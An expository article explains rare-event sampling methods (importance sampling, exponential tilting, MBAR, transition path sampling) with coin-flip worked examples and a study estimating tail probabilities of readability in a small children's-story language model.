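# Rare-event sampling and the probability of unlikely failures in learned systems

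## Why ordinary sampling fails for rare events

Rare-event sampling methods use simulation to estimate the probability of outcomes so unlikely that ordinary test runs almost never produce them. They steer simulations towards those outcomes, then correct for the steering so that the estimate still applies to the original system. Physicists, chemists and engineers developed most of these methods, and researchers now also apply them to learned systems (classifiers, controllers and language models trained on data). The methods change only the choice of test runs, and do not alter the target system, which is the model or process whose failure probability is being estimated.

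Rare-event sampling began with radiation shielding. A good shield stops nearly every particle, but a reactor emits so many that even a tiny fraction getting through can be an unacceptable dose, as *Rare event simulation in radiation transport* explains. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, traces importance sampling, the oldest of the methods, to two June 1949 papers on this problem by Herman Kahn and Gerald Goertzel, who at first called it "quota sampling". Telecommunications engineers later faced the same difficulty with overflowing data buffers, chemists with molecules that seldom change shape, and structural engineers with the collapse of sound buildings.

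### The error of plain Monte Carlo

Suppose that every run of the target system has a score that measures how close the run came to the event of concern. The tail probability p is the chance that the score passes a given threshold. Plain Monte Carlo estimates p as the fraction of n independent runs whose scores pass the threshold. *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021) reports that physicists there were using the name "Monte Carlo" by 1947.

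The size of the error takes only a few steps to derive. Write 1 for a run that passes the threshold and 0 for a run that does not. This quantity has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent copies therefore has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its standard deviation is the square root of that. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

When p is small, the relative error is very nearly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of hits. A hundred expected hits therefore give a relative error of about 10%, whether they come from a thousand runs or a trillion.

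We divide the error by p because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event is off by only a billionth, even though it misses the event entirely. For this reason, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that an estimate of a tiny probability is meaningful only if its error is small relative to the probability itself.

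If p = 0.00001, or one in a hundred thousand, a million runs yield ten hits on average and a relative error of 32%. Ten million runs reduce the error to 10%. At one second per run, that takes about four months of computing, which several machines could share. If p = 0.000000001, or one in a billion, a relative error of 10% requires a hundred billion runs, or some 3,200 years at the same speed. With only ten million runs, the relative error is 1,000%. There is a 99% chance of no hits, which gives an estimate of zero. In nearly all the remaining cases there is a single hit, which gives an estimate of one in ten million, a hundred times too high.

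A relative error of 10% is also a fairly weak guarantee, since it is one standard deviation. By the normal approximation to the number of hits, it takes roughly 384/p runs to come within 10% of p with 95% confidence. A different confidence level changes the constant but not the factor 1/p. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) starts from the same point, that plain Monte Carlo needs on the order of 1/p runs for any fixed relative accuracy.

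Observing no events still gives an upper bound on their probability. If the true probability is p, then n independent runs all miss the event with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for small p, so after n runs without an event, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. For example, if none of 1,500 patients had a given reaction, its rate is probably below 1 in 500.

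The rule gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be just under 3/n or a million times lower, and a tester can't tell which from the runs. The rule also assumes that the test runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the runs that matter later. Lowering the bound to one in a billion requires three billion runs without a failure, which is fewer than the hundred billion above but still infeasible for most systems.

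### Twenty coin flips

The probability of getting at least 18 heads in 20 fair coin flips can be calculated exactly, which makes it a useful small example for checking each method. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences. Of these, 190 have exactly 18 heads, 20 have exactly 19, and one has 20, so the probability is 211/1,048,576, or about 0.0002.

A plain Monte Carlo sample of one set of 20 flips has a relative variance (the variance divided by p²) of (1 − p)/p, or about 4,970. Averaging n sets divides this figure by n, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 497,000 sets, or nearly ten million flips. After a thousand sets, the estimate still has an 82% chance of being zero. The chance of seeing at least one success reaches 95% after about 15,000 sets.

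This event is common by the standards of the field. The coin is a test case because we know the exact answer, and because a set of flips is built up one random step at a time, like the systems discussed below.

### Trajectories, and where the chance comes from

A trajectory is one complete random run of the target system. It consists of steps x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and each step has a known probability given the steps before it. The probability of the whole trajectory is the product:

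P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

For the coin, every factor is ½. In a simulated molecule, a step moves the atoms a little further under the forces between them and adds a random kick from the surrounding fluid, drawn from a distribution that the simulation specifies. In a driving simulator, the random part of a step might be another driver's manoeuvre or sensor noise, and the controller under test reacts to it. In *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006) mention a similar random model of air traffic, in which the rare event is two aircraft coming too close to each other.

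Language models already fit this form. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt together with its completion as a trajectory, and the probability of the completion as the product of its next-token probabilities. The next token may depend on all the text so far, whereas the molecule's next step depends only on where its atoms are now and how they are moving. Treating the whole text so far as the current state removes this difference.

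The probability p is hard to calculate even when we know the probability of each trajectory, because p is a sum over every trajectory in the rare set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible completions of 100 tokens. Sampling is the only practical way to estimate such a sum, but plain sampling soon stops producing examples as events get rarer. Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million completions directly from a small model trained on children's stories, and many of the bins at the far ends of their histograms stayed empty.

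Randomness can enter a learned system in two places, one of which is the input. An image classifier usually gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so retesting that image gives no new information, and the only randomness is in which images it receives. The tail probability is then P(g(X) ≥ γ), where g is the fixed function that the network computes, X is a random input and γ is the threshold. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) studies this case. The probability depends on the distribution chosen for X, so a poor choice makes the result less meaningful.

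The randomness can also come from the output, since a language model that samples its tokens can answer the same prompt differently each time. The model itself then supplies the distribution. Dorman and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and study random completions. They contrast this with earlier work by Wu and Hilton, who varied the prompt and asked how often the model would produce one particular rare token.

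When a system is in use, both the prompts it receives and its responses to a given prompt can vary randomly, and the overall failure rate can be the same whichever source of randomness is responsible. A rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt fails once in a million attempts, or that one prompt in a million fails every time. Repeating a single prompt ten million times would probably reveal the first problem but almost certainly miss the second.

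### Scores and committors

For the coin, the natural score is the number of heads. One of the scores Dorman and colleagues used was a readability index, because a model meant to write for small children fails if its prose is hard to read. A driving study might use the smallest distance between two cars. Unlike a record of success or failure, such scores distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run, and most of the methods need that gradation to steer sampling toward failures. The name for the score varies by field. Dorman and colleagues call it an "observable", and L'Ecuyer and colleagues use "importance function" for a score that they attach to each state along the way.

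A score can mislead, however. For example, two cars may be close together because they are about to collide or because they are parked. Ideally, a steering method would use the committor, which is the probability that a partial trajectory, continued normally, ends in the rare event. For a language model, this is also called the prefix value function. L'Ecuyer and colleagues define the committor for a system that moves at random between states as the chance of reaching the rare set from the current state before returning to a safe one.

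In the coin example, if the first ten flips are all heads, at least eight of the remaining ten must also be heads, so the committor is 56/1,024, about 5.5%. With nine heads it falls to 11/1,024, with eight to 1/1,024, and with seven or fewer it is zero. Averaging these values over all possible first halves gives the original probability. One sequence has ten heads, ten have nine and 45 have eight, so the average is (1 × 56 + 10 × 11 + 45 × 1)/1,024², which is 211/1,048,576. The committor of an empty trajectory is p, so anyone who knew the committor everywhere would already know p. Practical methods therefore use approximations to it.

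### Weights and the ideal proposal

The alternative to waiting for the event is to draw trajectories from a different distribution Q, the proposal distribution, under which the event is common. Each sample then carries an importance weight, its probability under the target system divided by its probability under the proposal:

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

If the proposal is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a particular sequence with 18 heads and two tails has weight 0.5²⁰/(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²), or about 0.0006. The loaded coin produces that sequence about 1,600 times as often as a fair coin would, and the weight corrects for this. Adding up the weights of the samples in the rare set and dividing by n gives an estimate whose average is exactly p, as long as Q can produce every trajectory in the rare set that P can.

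An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in a single run when the proposal is poor. Choi and Glynn describe a sampler that often reaches the rare set, with moderate weights, but has not yet visited the part of the set that is most probable under P, where the weights are huge. The estimate then falls far below p, yet it looks reliable because the spread among the samples is small.

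A common summary of the weights is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones. The usual formula scales the weights to add up to 1, then divides 1 by the sum of their squares. If one sample out of 100 holds half the total weight and the rest share the other half equally, the effective sample size is about 4. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the formula to a 1992 report by Kong and shows that it rests on several doubtful approximations. The effective sample size it gives can never fall below 1, even for an estimator with infinite variance, and does not take into account what quantity is being estimated.

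This last flaw is serious for rare events. In plain sampling every weight is 1, so 10,000 sets of fair flips have an effective sample size of 10,000, even in the 13% of cases where no set has 18 or more heads. Restricting the formula to samples inside the rare set helps, because for plain sampling it then gives the number of hits. But it still cannot detect a region that contains no samples.

The best possible proposal is the original distribution conditioned on the rare event. Let W be the contribution of one sample, which is its weight P(x)/Q(x) if it falls in the rare set and zero otherwise. The average of W is p, so its variance is zero only if W equals p on every draw. Every sample must therefore fall in the rare set and satisfy P(x)/Q(x) = p, which means that Q(x) is P(x)/p inside the rare set and zero outside it. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression*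 (2019) points out that one sample from this distribution gives the exact value of p.

The formula for the ideal proposal contains p, the probability being estimated. *State-dependent Importance Sampling for Estimating Expectations of Functionals of Sums* (2022) calls the ideal proposal impractical for this reason. In the coin example, the ideal proposal picks each of the 211 successful sequences with probability 1/211, and every weight is 211/1,048,576. Computing that weight requires counting the 211 sequences first. One can draw from the ideal proposal without the count by flipping sets of fair coins until a set succeeds, but this is plain sampling and takes about 4,970 sets per draw.

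The ideal proposal can also be written step by step. The probability of each step is its ordinary probability multiplied by the committor after the step and divided by the committor before it. For the first flip, this gives heads a probability of 191/211, about 0.905, and once two tails have appeared, every remaining flip must be heads. A coin with a constant 90% chance of heads is therefore a reasonable approximation, although it sometimes gives a third tail, which wastes the sample. *Rare event computation in deterministic chaotic systems using genealogical particle analysis* (2015) notes that a proposal close to the ideal one should also reduce the variance substantially. The loaded coin is one of a general class of such approximations, called tilted distributions, which multiply the original probability of each trajectory by an exponential of its score.

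## Sampling from a changed distribution and reweighting

The weighted estimate used in importance sampling is right on average because of one line of algebra. Let 1_A(x) equal 1 if the trajectory x falls in the rare set A, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

p = Σ P(x) 1_A(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × 1_A(x) = E_Q[w(x) 1_A(x)]

where the sums run over all trajectories and E_Q is an average over draws from the proposal. The variance of a single draw is the average of its square minus p². The square contains the weight twice, and one of the two turns the average over Q back into an average over P, so that E_Q[w² 1_A] = E_P[w 1_A]. Dividing by p² leaves

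relative variance per sample = E_P[w | A]/p − 1

Here E_P[w | A] is the average weight of the failures the target system would produce. In plain sampling every weight is 1, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)/p. A proposal therefore has to make the target system's typical failures common. If it instead produces many failures of other kinds, it can do worse than plain sampling.

### Exponential tilting

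Write φ(x) for the score of a trajectory. The tilted distribution with parameter s is

Q_s(x) = P(x) e^(sφ(x)) / Z(s), with Z(s) = E_P[e^(sφ(x))]

The normaliser Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight is w(x) = Z(s) e^(−sφ(x)), which depends on the trajectory only through its score.

For the coin, the score is the number of heads, and each head contributes a factor of e^s. The tilted flips therefore stay independent, each landing heads with probability e^s/(1 + e^s), and Z(s) = ((1 + e^s)/2)²⁰. Setting s = ln 9 gives a 90% chance of heads and Z = 5²⁰. At least 18 heads then come up in 68% of sets. The weights are about 0.00064 for 18 heads, 0.00007 for 19 and 0.000008 for 20, and their average over the 211 successful sequences is 0.00058. Dividing this average by p and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of about 1.9, against 4,970 for plain sampling, so tilted sampling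 needs roughly 2,600 times fewer samples for the same accuracy.

| Chance of heads | How often the event occurs | Relative variance per set | Sets for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no tilt) | 0.02% | 4,970 | 497,000 |
| 0.7 | 3.5% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 0.9 | 68% | 1.9 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 50 | 5,000 |

The 0.99 coin almost always succeeds, yet it gives worse estimates than the 0.7 coin. Of the 211 successful sequences, 190 have exactly 18 heads, and the 0.99 coin produces one of those in only 1.6% of sets. A sample of 100 sets has about a one in five chance of containing none of them. The estimate is then about a tenth of the true value, and its spread is small, so there is no sign of the error. Choi and Glynn describe this problem, which here results from tilting too hard.

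### Choosing the tilt

Large-deviation theory, the study of exponentially small probabilities, supplies a rule for choosing s. Touchette (2011), in *A basic introduction to large deviations*, builds it from two functions. Let T be the number of steps and a = φ/T the average score per step. The scaled cumulant generating function λ(s) is the growth rate of the normaliser, and the rate function I(a) is the rate at which the probability of an average score a shrinks as the trajectory gets longer:

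λ(s) = lim (1/T) ln Z(s) as T → ∞

P(φ/T ≈ a) ≈ e^(−T I(a))

I(a) = max over s of [sa − λ(s)]

The second line leaves out factors that change more slowly than exponentially. For the fair coin, λ(s) = ln((1 + e^s)/2) and I(a) = a ln(2a) + (1 − a) ln(2(1 − a)). At a = 0.9 the rate is 0.368, so the estimate for 20 flips is e^(−20 × 0.368) = 0.00064. This is three times the true probability because the omitted factors still matter at 20 flips.

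The weights explain why the same functions pick out a good tilt. A failing run scores at least γ, so for positive s its weight is at most Z(s) e^(−sγ). The estimator therefore averages numbers that lie between zero and this ceiling and whose mean is p. If the ceiling is not far above p, they have little room to vary. Lowering it as far as possible means minimising ln Z(s) − sγ, and setting the derivative to zero gives

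d ln Z(s)/ds = γ

The left side is the mean score under the tilted distribution, so the best s by this criterion makes that mean equal the threshold. For a threshold of 18 heads in 20 flips, the tilted coin has a 90% chance of heads. When the steps are independent, the lowest ceiling is e^(−T I(γ/T)), which shrinks at the same exponential rate as p.

Earlier work proved that such tilts are optimal in the limit, and Sadowsky (1996) extended those proofs to a very general setting in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*. *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (2020) gives a simple condition for smooth rate functions, which the 0.99 coin violates: the tilt must aim at the boundary of the rare set, not its interior.

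"Optimal" here refers only to the exponential rate, so the relative variance can still grow as the event becomes rarer. For at least 180 heads in 200 flips, the probability falls to about 10⁻³³ and the relative variance of the 0.9 coin rises only to 7.6, so a 10% error takes about 760 sets of flips. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, prove that for systems driven by weak random noise of strength ε, the relative error of the standard tilt grows like ε^(−1/4) as the noise shrinks. The tilt moves samples to the most likely failure but does not account for how the edge of the rare set curves around it. They also fitted a proposal to this curvature, and its relative error fell as the event became rarer in a test that reached probabilities of about 10⁻²⁰³.

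### Weights along a trajectory

The weight of a trajectory is a product with one factor per step:

w(x) = [P(x₁)/Q(x₁)] × [P(x₂ | x₁)/Q(x₂ | x₁)] × …

Small mismatches therefore compound. Suppose the target is a fair coin and the proposal is a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, a bias unrelated to the event. Each flip multiplies the average squared weight by 1.0101. After 100 flips the average squared weight is 2.7, and after 1,000 it is about 23,000, so a million sequences have an effective sample size of about 43. The average squared weight minus 1 is the chi-squared divergence between target and proposal, and *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that it is central to the accuracy of importance sampling.

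Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that variance overstates the number of samples needed. They prove that this number is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over draws from P. For the 55% coin, D is 0.005 per flip, so a thousand flips need about 150 samples, to within a sizeable factor, rather than the 23,000 suggested by the variance. The number still grows exponentially with the number of flips, and 10,000 flips would need more than 10²¹ samples.

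The 0.9 coin avoids this problem even at 200 flips, although it is much further from fair. This is because the relevant divergence in Chatterjee and Diaconis's result for rare events is from P conditioned on the event, which is the ideal proposal, to Q. For 18 heads in 20 flips, e^D is 4,970 with a fair coin and 2.5 with the 0.9 coin. A difference between the proposal and the target system does little harm if failures differ from the target system in the same way, but all other differences compound. A proposal for long texts can introduce such differences at thousands of steps.

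### More than one way to fail

Now let the event be at least 18 heads or at least 18 tails, with probability 422/1,048,576. The 0.9 coin produces 18 tails about once in six quadrillion sets, and each such set has a weight of around a trillion. Any sample of practical size misses the tails half of the event and gives an estimate near 0.0002 when the answer is 0.0004. The samples look excellent, but the true relative variance is about 3 × 10¹⁵, against 2,500 for plain sampling.

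Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that tilts chosen by large-deviation theory can fail in this way. In their examples, the variance can shrink more slowly than that of plain sampling, grow as the event gets rarer, or be infinite. In each example, the event can happen in more than one way. The theory accounts only for the most likely way, because the others do not affect the exponential rate, but an unlikely one with very large weights can dominate the variance.

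Giving the other routes some of the samples fixes this. Suppose each set uses the 0.9 coin or a 0.1 coin with equal probability, and the weight divides P(x) by the average of the two proposal probabilities. The relative variance for the two-sided event is then 1.9 again. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities*, addressed the counterexamples with mixtures of this kind and proved them optimal in the limit. Choosing the mixture still requires knowing the routes. Li and colleagues concede that in high dimensions it is hard to verify that a single most likely failure dominates, and a driving policy has no symmetry like the coin's.

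### The cross-entropy method

When no formula for the right tilt exists, samples can be used to fit one. The cross-entropy method takes a family of proposals Q_θ and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal P(x | A), in the sense of the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Importance Sampling via Variational Optimization* (2012) gives a practical reason for this choice of measure, which is that one can calculate it exactly for simple proposals and estimate it from samples for complex ones. Only one part of the divergence depends on θ, so minimising it amounts to maximising E_P[1_A(x) ln Q_θ(x)]. With samples x₁, …, x_n from the current proposal and their weights, this becomes

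maximise over θ: Σᵢ w(xᵢ) 1_A(xᵢ) ln Q_θ(xᵢ)

which is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting to the failures found so far, each counted according to its weight. For a coin, the solution is the weighted average fraction of heads among the successful sets.

At the start there are no successes to fit, so the method raises the threshold in stages. Suppose each round sets the threshold at the highest score that at least a tenth of the samples reach. Ignoring sampling noise, the fair coin gives a threshold of 13 heads, and the fit raises the chance of heads to 0.68. The next round gives a threshold of 16 and a chance of heads of 0.81. With that coin, a quarter of the sets have 18 heads or more, and the last fit gives 0.905, which is almost as good as 0.9.

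The family of distributions limits how good the fit can be. For the two-sided event, the average fraction of heads among successes is one half, so the closest single coin is the fair one and the method gains nothing. The fit can also be poor by chance, since it may depend on a few large weights. Li and colleagues compared a cross-entropy sampler with their own methods and found that it beat the standard tilt, but its errors were occasionally so large that they plotted the median of 20 repetitions. The same fitting problem occurs on a larger scale when a neural network replaces the coin's single parameter.

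### Umbrella sampling and MBAR

One tilt is efficient near one score only, as Touchette points out, so mapping a whole tail takes several. Umbrella sampling, which Torrie and Valleau introduced in 1977 for molecular simulations that kept getting stuck behind energy barriers, combines samples from several overlapping distributions. With K tilts s₁, …, s_K, N_k samples from tilt k and N samples in all, the pooled samples follow the mixture

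Q_mix(x) = Σₖ (N_k/N) P(x) e^(sₖφ(x)) / Z(sₖ)

The target probability P(x) cancels from the weight:

w_mix(x) = P(x)/Q_mix(x) = 1 / Σₖ (N_k/N) e^(sₖφ(x)) / Z(sₖ)

Given the samples, the weights therefore need only scores and normalisers. Most systems have no formula for the normalisers, but each one is an average under P, Z(sⱼ) = E_P[e^(sⱼφ(x))], and the pooled samples can estimate that average like any other:

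Z(sⱼ) = (1/N) Σᵢ w_mix(xᵢ) e^(sⱼφ(xᵢ)), for j = 1, …, K

The unknowns appear on both sides, because w_mix contains all of them. A simple way to solve the equations is to start with every Z at 1, compute the right-hand sides, put the results back in and repeat until the values settle. Multiplying every Z by the same constant gives another solution, so the equations fix only ratios. Including the untilted distribution sets the scale, since Z(0) is exactly 1. The tail probability is then

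p ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ w_mix(xᵢ) 1_A(xᵢ)

In *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*, Shirts and Chodera (2008) named this method the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), after an older method for two distributions. MBAR avoids the bias that earlier techniques introduced by sorting samples into histogram bins. Shirts and Chodera report that with large samples it has the lowest variance of any known estimator for such data. Their derivation was dense, so this section follows the simpler one that Shirts (2017) gave in *Reweighting from the mixture distribution*. The simpler derivation also explains why the equations don't use the tilt that each sample came from, since only the samples' probability under the mixture matters once they are pooled.

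Pooling also limits how large the weights can get when the tilt is badly chosen. If half the sets come from the fair coin and half from the 0.9 coin, no weight can exceed 2, so the two-sided event no longer produces trillion-fold weights. The half of the event that the 0.9 coin almost never produces is still hard to find, because it has to come from the fair sets, where it is also rare.

The score distributions of neighbouring tilts must also overlap, because the estimated ratio of their normalisers depends on scores that both tilts produce. If hardly any samples have such scores, the estimate depends on only a few samples. As the trajectory length T increases, the gap between two tilts' mean scores grows in proportion to T, but the spread of each tilt's scores grows only as √T. The number of tilts needed therefore grows roughly as √T, which is much slower than exponential growth.

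All of this requires samples from the tilted distributions. For independent coin flips, these can be generated by flipping a biased coin. But a language model's tokens depend on one another, and Touchette warns that even in a simple chain of dependent steps, tilting each step separately does not reproduce the tilted distribution of whole trajectories. A step that adds nothing to the score may make high scores more likely later, so its correct probability depends on everything that could follow. The Metropolis algorithm avoids this calculation by proposing changes to an existing sample and accepting or rejecting them. This requires only ratios of probabilities, so Z(s) cancels. Dorman and colleagues generated their tilted completions with a version of the Metropolis algorithm designed for trajectories, then used MBAR to pool them with 200,000 completions drawn directly from the model.

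## Transition path sampling in molecules and in text

Transition path sampling, which comes from chemistry, applies the Metropolis algorithm to whole trajectories. A molecule may hold one shape for a millisecond and then switch to another within a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so an ordinary simulation spends almost all its computing time on the period before the switch. Christoph Dellago, Peter Bolhuis, David Chandler and Phillip Geissler developed the method in the late 1990s to simulate only the switch. It starts from a single trajectory in which the switch happens and changes that trajectory repeatedly to produce others. The method doesn't require knowing the molecule's route beforehand, hence the title of their 2002 review, *Throwing Ropes Over Rough Mountain Passes, in the Dark*.

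The successive trajectories form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state, here an entire trajectory, depends only on the state before it. Chemists usually want the chain to sample P(x | A), the distribution of trajectories that start in one shape and end in the other. The chain can also sample a tilted distribution Q_s, as Dorman and colleagues did with text.

### Shooting moves and the acceptance rule

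In the basic move, called shooting, the algorithm picks a random cut point in the current trajectory, keeps everything before it, and runs the target system from there to produce a new ending. It then either accepts the new trajectory as the next state or rejects it and counts the old one again in all averages.

With molecules, the algorithm can also slightly change the atoms' velocities at the cut point and compute the motion forwards and backwards in time, because the equations of motion are reversible. A language model generates text only from beginning to end, so a shooting move can replace the end of a text but not its beginning.

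The acceptance rule has to make the chain visit each trajectory in proportion to Q_s. It is enough that, for any two trajectories x and x′, moves from x to x′ are as frequent as moves from x′ to x:

Q_s(x) M(x→x′) α(x→x′) = Q_s(x′) M(x′→x) α(x′→x)

Here M is the probability of proposing the move and α the probability of accepting it. The Metropolis algorithm satisfies this condition by setting

α(x→x′) = min(1, r), with r = Q_s(x′) M(x′→x) / [Q_s(x) M(x→x′)]

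Now write k for the part of the trajectory that the move keeps, y for the old ending and y′ for the new one. If there are T equally likely cut points, the four terms are

Q_s(x) = P(k) P(y | k) e^(sφ(x)) / Z(s)

Q_s(x′) = P(k) P(y′ | k) e^(sφ(x′)) / Z(s)

M(x→x′) = P(y′ | k)/T

M(x′→x) = P(y | k)/T

In the ratio r, the factors P(k), Z(s) and T cancel because both trajectories share them. The probability of the new ending also cancels, since it appears once as part of the new trajectory's probability and once as the probability of proposing it. The same happens to the old ending, which leaves

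r = e^(s[φ(x′) − φ(x)])

When s is positive, the algorithm therefore always accepts a move that raises the score, and it accepts a move that lowers the score by d with probability e^(−sd). If the old and new trajectories differ in length, they have different numbers of cut points, so r is also multiplied by the old length divided by the new length. By the same derivation, a chain that samples P(x | A) accepts the new trajectory if it is still in the rare set and rejects it otherwise.

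In a conference talk, Dorman and colleagues use the example of the prompt "The sky is" with a tilt towards complicated prose. One proposal raises the readability index from −3.86 to 2.26, and the algorithm accepts it automatically. The next proposal changes the last word from "dazzling" to "cloudy", which lowers the index to 0.91. The acceptance probability is 0.87, which corresponds to s of about 0.1. The algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.94, and so rejects the change.

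The base probabilities cancel, so the chain needs only completions and their scores. Dorman and colleagues point out that outsiders could therefore study a model whose weights are secret. The outsiders would still need an interface that can resume generation from a truncated completion, and they would also need the token probabilities to compute a score such as the completion's own probability.

In the coin example, the algorithm keeps the first c flips, with c chosen uniformly from 0 to 19, and redraws the rest with a fair coin. At s = ln 9, it accepts a change from 18 heads to 16 with probability 9⁻² = 1/81 and always accepts a change from 16 to 18. Although the redrawn flips come from a fair coin, in the long run the chain produces sequences as if from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, and 68% of them have at least 18 heads.

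### From rare trajectories to a probability

Such a chain produces examples of the rare event but does not by itself give the event's probability. If the chain samples P(x | A), every state is a success, whether p is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. If it samples the tilted distribution, the 68% applies to the 0.9 coin, and converting it to a probability under the fair coin requires Z(s), which the acceptance rule was designed to avoid computing.

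The tilted chain does give the ratio between the probabilities of scores that it visits often. It produces 18 heads 1.5 times as often as 17. Each extra head multiplies the tilted probability by 9, so the fair coin produces 18 heads 1.5/9, or one sixth, as often as 17. This matches the number of sequences for each score (190 and 1,140). To turn such ratios into a probability, we have to continue them down to scores that the fair coin produces regularly. The chain at s = ln 9 produces ten heads, the fair coin's most common result, only about six times in a million, so we need chains at several weaker tilts to cover the scores in between. MBAR combines the chains.

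Transition interface sampling, which Titus van Erp, Daniele Moroni and Peter Bolhuis introduced in 2003, places a series of levels between ordinary behaviour and the rare event. For each level, a separate chain samples only trajectories that reach it, and the fraction of these that also reach the next level estimates a conditional probability. The product of the fractions estimates the probability of getting from the first level to the last. To obtain a reaction rate, chemists multiply this product by how often the molecule crosses the first level, which they can measure in an ordinary simulation.

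With levels at 13, 15, 17 and 18 heads, the coin's fractions are

0.132 × 0.157 × 0.062 × 0.156 = 0.0002

None of these probabilities is small, so each is easy to estimate. If the samples were independent, a relative error of 10% would require about 3,240 sets per level, or about 13,000 in total, compared with 497,000 for plain sampling. The actual number needed is higher because consecutive trajectories from shooting moves share their beginnings, so the samples are not independent.

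### Slow mixing and isolated routes

The computation required depends on how quickly the chain replaces all parts of a trajectory. Suppose the current sequence has 18 heads, ten of them in the first ten flips. If the algorithm redraws the last ten flips, it accepts the result about 7% of the time. If it redraws all 20, it accepts only about one attempt in 2,460, because a fresh sequence usually has around ten heads. Averaged over all the sequences the tilted chain visits, it accepts about one complete redraw in 320. Complete redraws make up only one in 20 moves, so the first flip gets a fresh value roughly once every 6,500 moves.

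Dorman and colleagues describe the same problem in text. In a 100-token completion, only about 5% of proposals replace the fifth token. Those proposals also discard nearly all the text that made the score extreme, so the algorithm rejects most of them. As a result, the completions from one chain tend to share an opening long after their endings have changed.

The problem is worse when separate routes lead to the event. In the earlier example of at least 18 heads or at least 18 tails, a chain that moves only among successful sequences can cross from mostly heads to mostly tails only by redrawing almost everything and landing directly in the other group. This happens about once in 68,000 moves, even though plain sampling produces a sequence from each group about once in 5,000 sets. A chain of 10,000 moves will therefore most likely stay in the group it started in.

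Common checks can miss this failure. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, and a value close to 1 indicates that the chains agree. Suppose the score is the number of heads or the number of tails, whichever is larger. Chains stuck in sequences of mostly heads then have the same score distribution as chains stuck in sequences of mostly tails, so the statistic is close to 1 even though no chain has crossed between the two groups. If every chain starts with mostly heads, even comparing the sequences themselves would not reveal the half of the event with mostly tails.

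### Readability in a model of children's stories

The fullest application to a language model so far is by Dorman and colleagues, physicists at the University of Nottingham, who presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. They used TinyStories-8M, a model of children's stories with about eight million parameters, because it was small enough that they could generate millions of completions. Each completion was 100 tokens long and continued the same prompt, about a big forest in which "there lived a rhinoc".

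They studied two scores separately. One was the logarithm of the completion's probability under the model. The other was the automated readability index:

index = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

An index of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. The researchers capped the index at 15, partly because it normally only goes up to 14 and partly because the chains moved better with the cap.

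For each score, they ran chains towards both tails, with ten tilts in each direction. Each chain began at the weakest tilt and moved to the next stronger one after 40,000 moves, so that it never jumped to a very different distribution. Ten parallel chains per direction produced 400,000 completions at each tilt, or about eight million per score. A shooting move regenerates 50 tokens on average, so these completions required about 400 million tokens. Drawing 4.2 million completions directly from the model used about 420 million tokens per score, so the comparison was fair in the number of tokens generated.

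The researchers discarded the first 10% of each run because it was still influenced by the starting point, and dropped every tilt whose Gelman–Rubin statistic was 1.1 or more. They also checked that neighbouring tilts overlapped enough for MBAR. About seven million completions remained, including the 200,000 drawn directly.

The pooled estimate reached much further into both tails than direct sampling did. The direct histogram of readability stopped at about the range of the training stories, while the pooled histogram extended well beyond it. According to the conference talk, the pooled estimate reached probabilities down to 10⁻¹⁴ with about a million samples, "a 10⁸ improvement" over direct sampling. Direct sampling would need 10¹⁴ completions to produce one such event on average, so the improvement is 10⁸ if a million samples are enough. With the eight million completions reported in the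 paper, it is closer to ten million. Both figures compare sample counts and assume the estimate is accurate, but nobody has independent values for these probabilities to check it against.

In the first of two accuracy tests, Dorman and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling entire chains, which accounts for the similarity between successive completions in a chain. In the tails, these intervals were far narrower relative to the estimates than those from direct sampling. But ten chains per direction are few to resample, and the spread between chains does not reflect any error that all of them share.

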